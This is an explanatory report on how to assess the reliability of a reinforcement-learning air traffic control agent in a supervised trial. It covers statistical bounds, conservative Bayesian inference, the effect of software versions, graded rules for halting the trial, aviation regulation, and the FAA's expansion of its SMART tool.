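Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the argument in terms of prediction in 1993. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, then after T hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

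T/(T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%, and the chance of 10,000 more is 9%. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim scientifically are "relatively modest".

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so by the 3/T bound, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

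A supervised trial doesn't have to meet targets this extreme, because the agent's mistakes pass through a controller before they reach a pilot. The arguments apply fully to any later claim that the agent could work without a controller. They also partly apply to ordinary reliability targets, since Butler and Finelli would class 1 failure in 100,000 hours as only moderate reliability, and demonstrating even that would take half a century of operation in one sector.

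### Combining the trial with prior evidence

Before a trial starts, engineers already have design reviews, simulation results and experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the operating record, but it requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the trial. If the trial produces few or no failures, a prior chosen for convenience and without justification can determine the conclusion.

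Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no rate is credible. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. For a claim that the rate is below p, after n units of operation without failure, the resulting confidence is approximately

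θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

In effect, the worst prior puts all the assessor's doubt on a rate just above p, where it is hardest to rule out.

In the car example, suppose the goal is for the car to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that it meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who ignores prior evidence needs 275 million miles, and one with only 10% prior confidence needs 476 million. Careful use of weak prior evidence can therefore require more testing than ignoring it.

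The same formula applies to the trial. Suppose the claim is that the controller and agent have fewer than 1 loss per 1,000 sector hours, and the engineering goal is 1 per 100,000.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met (illustration) | Loss-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 755 |
| 50% | 2,970 |
| 10% | 5,190 |
| No prior used (the 3/T bound) | 3,000 |

The prior in the first row would make a nine-week trial worthwhile, but it would be hard to justify today. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving the prior from how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, have proved safe in service. The Bluebird agents have no such record, so the prior would have to come mainly from conventional parts that engineers can verify, such as a simple program that blocks any clearance through an occupied level.

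No length of clean operation can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor offered no evidence about rates below it. For a claim of 1 loss in 100,000 hours, even 90% confidence in a goal 100 times stricter would only cut the clean operation required from 51 years to 13, which is still too long for a trial.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more practical use of the method, in which deployment grows in stages. Assessors calculate a conservative probability of no failure over the next limited period, and if the system then runs without failure, they can make a tighter prediction for the period after that. A trial might support a useful claim about its next 100 hours long before it could support one about the next 100,000.

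### Changing conditions and new software versions

All these calculations need some stability, and the simple formulas assume a constant failure rate and independent hours, miles or inputs. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing rate makes the task harder, because testers must then estimate it separately for each period. A trial from January to March includes hardly any summer thunderstorms or holiday traffic, so its 3/T bound applies only to winter conditions. Zhao and colleagues treat a move to a new environment as a separate problem, with its own unknown failure rate.

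Dependence between hours is harder to detect. If one frozen radar feed causes three losses of separation in ten minutes, they are closer to one event than three. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. Assessors can then state how confident they are that failures cluster, instead of assuming that failures are independent.

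A software update raises a more basic problem, because the hours before it were logged by a different program. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version. If engineers update the trial software every month, no version accumulates more than about 490 hours. The bound then never falls below 6 losses per 1,000 hours, however many years the trial lasts, so the trial cannot demonstrate any improvement that the updates may bring.

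Some of the old evidence can carry over if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse. In the car example, Zhao and colleagues assume that the old version has completed its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the old version's 69 million because the strong prior confidence was in the old version's design, and it applies to the new version only through a doubtful comparison.

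With the trial's illustrative figures, the equivalent is about 200 hours at 99% confidence and 1,900 at 80%. That gap makes it worth comparing the two versions directly. If they give the same recommendation in 100,000 situations drawn independently from recorded traffic, then by the 3/T bound they differ in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such situations. That might justify high confidence after a change meant only to speed up the display. A retrained policy would probably give different recommendations in thousands of the 100,000 situations, and assessors would have to judge whether those differences were improvements.

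## Deciding whether to continue, restrict or stop the trial

A trial lasting months is too short to measure rare events well, so somebody has to act on weaker evidence, such as a few bad recommendations or one assessor's report. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* gives this job to the trial's oversight board, which sets the entry and exit criteria. The paper acknowledges that the board would have no precedent, and leaves open who can halt the trial and on what basis.

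### A graded scheme

A board that meets once a month can't respond to a bad recommendation within seconds, so people closer to the traffic also need authority to restrict or stop the trial. The table sets out one proposed scheme, and its thresholds are only illustrative.

| Response | Trigger | Who decides | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to manual control | Bad data, or an unsafe recommendation | Software for data faults, otherwise the supervising controller or safety officer | Ten minutes of clean data, or an assessor's finding that the recommendation was an isolated slip |
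| Restriction to lighter traffic or fewer clearance types | A fault that appears only in recognisable conditions | The NATS safety manager, who informs the board | No repeat in fresh exercises and probe scenarios that include those conditions |
| Suspension pending investigation | A loss of separation after the controller followed the agent's advice, the same safety fault in two reviews in a row, or a fault nobody can explain | The safety officer or safety manager | A board decision, once someone outside the trial team has confirmed the cause and the agent has run cleanly in shadow mode |
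| Requalification | A change to the agent or its conditions, or a suspension traced to the policy | The board, with the CAA's agreement | A pass in MBT on new exercises, then a period in shadow mode |

Returning to manual control is technically easy because the controller already issues every clearance. The software hides the recommendations, and the sector works as it does today. An unnecessary stop therefore does little harm, and the controller and safety officer should be able to order one without giving a reason, but restarting the trial should be harder.

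A controller who has come to rely on the agent may struggle if its advice disappears in heavy traffic. Traffic during the trial should therefore never exceed what the controller could handle alone.

"Unsafe" also needs a narrow definition. If 4% of recommendations failed to ensure separation and a controller saw 50 per shift, a rule that stopped the agent after each failure would stop it about twice a shift. The immediate stop could apply only to advice that would leave the controller less than two minutes to prevent a loss of separation. Assessors would count the other failures in their reviews.

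The case study suggests "circuit breakers", programs that take protective action when a measure such as the override rate crosses a threshold. Automatic action suits data faults, which require little judgement. An unusual override rate can have many causes, so a person should investigate it.

If engineers restrict the agent by removing climbs from its available actions, it may recommend an action that the policy originally rated far below a climb. Suppose the policy gives a climb a probability of 0.7, a left turn 0.2 and no action 0.1. Without the climb, the left turn rises to 0.67 and becomes the recommendation. It would be safer to leave the policy unchanged and show nothing whenever it chooses a climb. Restricting the agent to lighter traffic would not prevent every fault, since the published avoidance policy had its one loss of separation with only two aircraft in the sky.

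### Two bad reviews and normal metrics

Suppose the March review finds a failure to ensure separation in three of twelve sessions, and the April review finds the same. In each case the agent recommended a climb through the level of a crossing aircraft and relied on a later turn to keep the two aircraft apart. No losses of separation have occurred, and conflict alerts, overrides and fuel use all look normal.

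If earlier reviews found such failures in one session in 20, the chance of three or more in a single review would be about 2%. The chance of two such reviews in a row would be about 1 in 2,600 if the reviews were independent. They aren't entirely independent, because the same assessors may have applied a new, stricter standard in both, but chance alone is still a poor explanation for the failures.

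After the March review, the safety manager should hide recommendations to climb through occupied levels from the display and ask for extra sessions. Assessors can keep grading the hidden recommendations. When the same fault appears in the April review, the safety manager suspends the trial.

No aircraft came close to another, but this may be because the supervising controllers were issuing the missing turn themselves. When a controller accepts the agent's climb and then adds a turn, it doesn't count as an override, so the override rate wouldn't include these corrections. Repeated omissions of this kind would probably cause the agent to fail MBT, and it would be odd to hold it to a lower standard when the aircraft are carrying passengers.

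The investigation can start by running the recommended climbs in the digital twin to check whether the complaint is justified. If the aircraft stay separated in every run, an outside panel that doesn't know the first verdict should grade the same recordings before the board lifts the suspension.

If the fault is real, engineers can use the frozen policy to help work out when it began. They can run the current program on traffic recorded in the first month. If it recommends the same faulty climbs, and the logs from that month contain the same advice, the flaw was there from the start and earlier reviews missed it. If the logged advice differs for the same inputs, the software around the policy has changed. If the program performs badly only on the new traffic, the traffic or the data feed is the more likely cause.

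If the flaw is in the policy itself, developers can either retrain the agent, which must then be requalified, or add a simple rule that permanently blocks climbs through occupied levels. The rule is easier to verify, but somebody must still check what the agent recommends when the rule blocks a climb.

### Changes that void earlier evidence

Keane and colleagues note that the CAA recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link each claim about a system to its evidence. A case like this would help the board see which claims lose their support when something changes:

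- **Retrained policy:** Assessors' grades, metrics on recommendations and the calibration of warning signals all lapse. Evidence about the radar feed and the twin's accuracy still stands.
- **New reward:** This takes effect through retraining, so the same evidence lapses. The critic's estimates also change meaning, and a metric that used to be independent of the reward may now be part of it.
- **Changed input feed:** Old grades still describe how the policy handles accurate data, but the live system needs new tests. Even a better feed can cause trouble. If the program measures the time since the last action in radar updates, ten updates mean a minute at six-second intervals but only 40 seconds at four-second intervals.
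- **Redrawn airspace:** Grades lapse for the routes that moved and for any traffic that now meets them. The assessors should test a sample of the other routes as well, because a turn on one can create a conflict on another.

A new display could invalidate the override record even if all the evidence about the agent still holds, because controllers may respond differently to the same advice when it is presented differently.

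These decisions depend on the team knowing which version of the policy produced each result. The case study calls for version control of the policy and records of its training data, reward design and test results, all kept up to date during the trial so that the board and the CAA's observers can audit them independently.

### Comparing two versions on the same traffic

The team can compare the old and new versions of the agent by running both on the same thousands of recorded traffic situations and logging their recommendations without acting on them. If the program picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, even a single version may recommend different actions for the same situation. The team should therefore run the old version twice to see how much variation is normal.

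Wherever the two versions make different recommendations, the twin calculates the risk of each, and assessors grade a random sample without knowing which version made which recommendation. Suppose the old version fails to ensure separation in 400 of 10,000 situations and the new one in 250. The new version may have corrected 230 of the old failures but introduced 80 new ones, and the totals don't show whether the new failures are more dangerous.

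New failures are a particular problem for a supervising controller, who has learned where the old version goes wrong and may no longer look closely elsewhere. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in experiments that a more accurate update can make a human and an AI system perform worse together if it makes mistakes where people had learned to trust the system. Before the new version goes live, controllers should see examples of its new failures and practise with it in a simulator.

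The second stage lets each version control simulated traffic from the same starting point. This reveals faults that build up over several clearances and can be missed when recommendations are checked one at a time. The traffic should include recordings from before the trial as well as during it. In trial recordings, the old version's accepted advice has already shaped the traffic, so the new version may never encounter the situations that its own decisions would create.

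### Binding rules and guidance

Although there is no regulatory route designed for this kind of agent, general aviation law would still apply to the trial. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which the UK kept when it left the EU, covers changes to a provider's "functional system", meaning its people, procedures and equipment. The provider must notify the regulator of a planned change and assess its safety. If the regulator decides to review the change, the provider can't put it into service without approval.

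The safety assessment must also specify monitoring criteria to show whether the changed service continues to meet its safety criteria. This is the closest binding law comes to requiring ongoing monitoring of the agent. The requirement applies to the service as a whole, so good results from the controller and agent together might satisfy it even if the agent's advice were getting worse.

The CAA's AI publications are guidance. CAP 2970, from 2024, sets out principles under five headings: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; contestability and redress; accountability and governance; and fairness and bias. The case study calls it "emerging but incomplete". A later strategy, CAP 3064, explains how the CAA plans to develop its approach to regulating AI. Neither sets a pass mark for an air traffic agent or specifies how often assessors should review one.

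EASA gives more detail in the second issue of its AI concept paper, also from 2024. It asks applicants to record data in service; set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods; watch for trends that erode safety margins; and resolve the problems they find. This is close to what the trial needs, but the paper is also guidance, and it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, leaving reinforcement learning for later.

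The paper's requirements depend on how much the system does by itself. Level 1 covers assistance to people, Level 2 covers teamwork with them, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3 because in simulation they choose actions and carry them out. The case study places its trial at the boundary of Levels 1 and 2 because its agent can only recommend actions. The same policy could therefore be subject to different requirements depending on whether a controller has to approve its advice.

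In November 2025, EASA began turning this work into rules by opening a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness. The proposal is not binding. It sets out a general framework, and provisions for particular areas of aviation are to follow.

The case study also says that the EU AI Act is likely to classify air traffic control as high-risk. The Act's annexes, as adopted in 2024, only partly support that. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its entry on critical infrastructure includes digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not air traffic. Annex I includes the EU's main aviation safety regulation, but only for unmanned aircraft and their equipment, and most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to products in that part of the annex.

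Another article of the Act amends the EU's aviation regulation, including for air traffic management. The European Commission must now take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. Similar duties may therefore apply to an air traffic agent in the EU through aviation law. The Act wouldn't govern a trial held only in the UK.

### How the FAA expanded SMART

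A US rollout shows how a trial can grow without public criteria for expanding it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched its Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) tool around Washington on 21 September 2026. SMART predicts congestion and suggests routes and schedules. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the chief executive of SMART's developer told NPR that the tool is for traffic managers, who look after the airspace as a whole, and that controllers still keep aircraft apart.

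A bad suggestion from SMART is therefore much less likely to cause a loss of separation than a bad clearance from the Bluebird agent. SMART also has a different purpose. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, it is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to "slow roll" the tool.

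The FAA announced the expansion to all 22 en route centres on 10 November. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, mentions an intermediate expansion to Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. As evidence for the nationwide move, the FAA cited 180 flights rerouted with SMART's help, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. On average, each flight was 10 minutes shorter and used almost 80 gallons less fuel.

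That is fewer than four flights a day over 50 days, and about 30 hours of flying time in all. The figures suggest some of the advice was useful, but they don't show how many suggestions staff rejected, how many made a flight longer, or how similar flights did without the tool. The FAA also gave one example of a faster route, for an unidentified cargo flight.

Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* reports that officials said phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion, but it gives no results from them. AVweb notes that the FAA's announcement didn't answer lawmakers' earlier questions about testing and training.

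On 1 December, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that, according to 24 House Democrats, the expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation. Bedford said the FAA had acted on requests from aviation stakeholders to test the tool on other routes. When a member asked for the benchmarks that showed the tool was ready, he described an embedded safety officer and the tool's separation from controllers' systems but named no benchmarks.

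The FAA may have had good internal evidence, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the tool met a standard or was just popular. The Bluebird trial could face the same pressure to expand if airlines liked the fuel savings and asked for a second sector. The board should set written requirements for expansion in advance, including safety results, and treat the agent's record in the first sector as only partial evidence of how it would perform in the second.

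### Who assesses, and who can stop the trial

Nearly everyone close to the trial would have a reason to want it to continue. NATS would hope for evidence that supports wider use, and the case study warns that pressure to publish may lead researchers to overstate what an agent can do. The CAA would also have a reason, because it would use the trial's data to develop its rules. As a result, even people acting in good faith would tend to treat borderline results as grounds to continue.

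MBT relies on instructors and assessors from NATS, a partner in the project. They know the standard and the airspace, and their decision to fail both Hawk and Falcon suggests they can be strict with their own project's work. A live trial should still include assessors from another air navigation provider, chosen by the CAA. Outside assessors may miss local details, so each could work with a NATS assessor, and both could write down their grades before discussing them. Their reports should go to the board and the CAA at the same time, so the project team can't soften them first.

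The developers should explain faults and propose repairs, but they shouldn't choose the sessions, grade them or vote on a restart. The board's chair should come from outside the project. If the board wants to relax a threshold after the trial has begun, it should have to get the CAA's agreement and give its reasons in writing. Otherwise, a series of small adjustments that each look reasonable could keep a failing agent in service.

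Britain has one advantage over the United States here, since NATS provides the service and the CAA regulates it, while the FAA does both jobs. House Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART and check whether the FAA has measurable standards for safety and reliability and a process for continuously monitoring performance (MeriTalk, *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*).

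People with formal authority to stop a trial are unlikely to use it if they fear the consequences. Nelson's *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* reports that the American controllers' union said in September that it had played no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART. In November, lawmakers cited reports of possible retaliation against staff who had raised safety concerns about the tool's rapid deployment. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI* says the FAA declined to comment, and the reports remain unproven.

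For the Bluebird trial, the safety officer should report to someone whose success doesn't depend on the project. A supervising controller who switches the agent off should have to record the time and, after the shift, the reason. Managers shouldn't count these stops against the controller, even when a replay shows that the agent's advice was sound.
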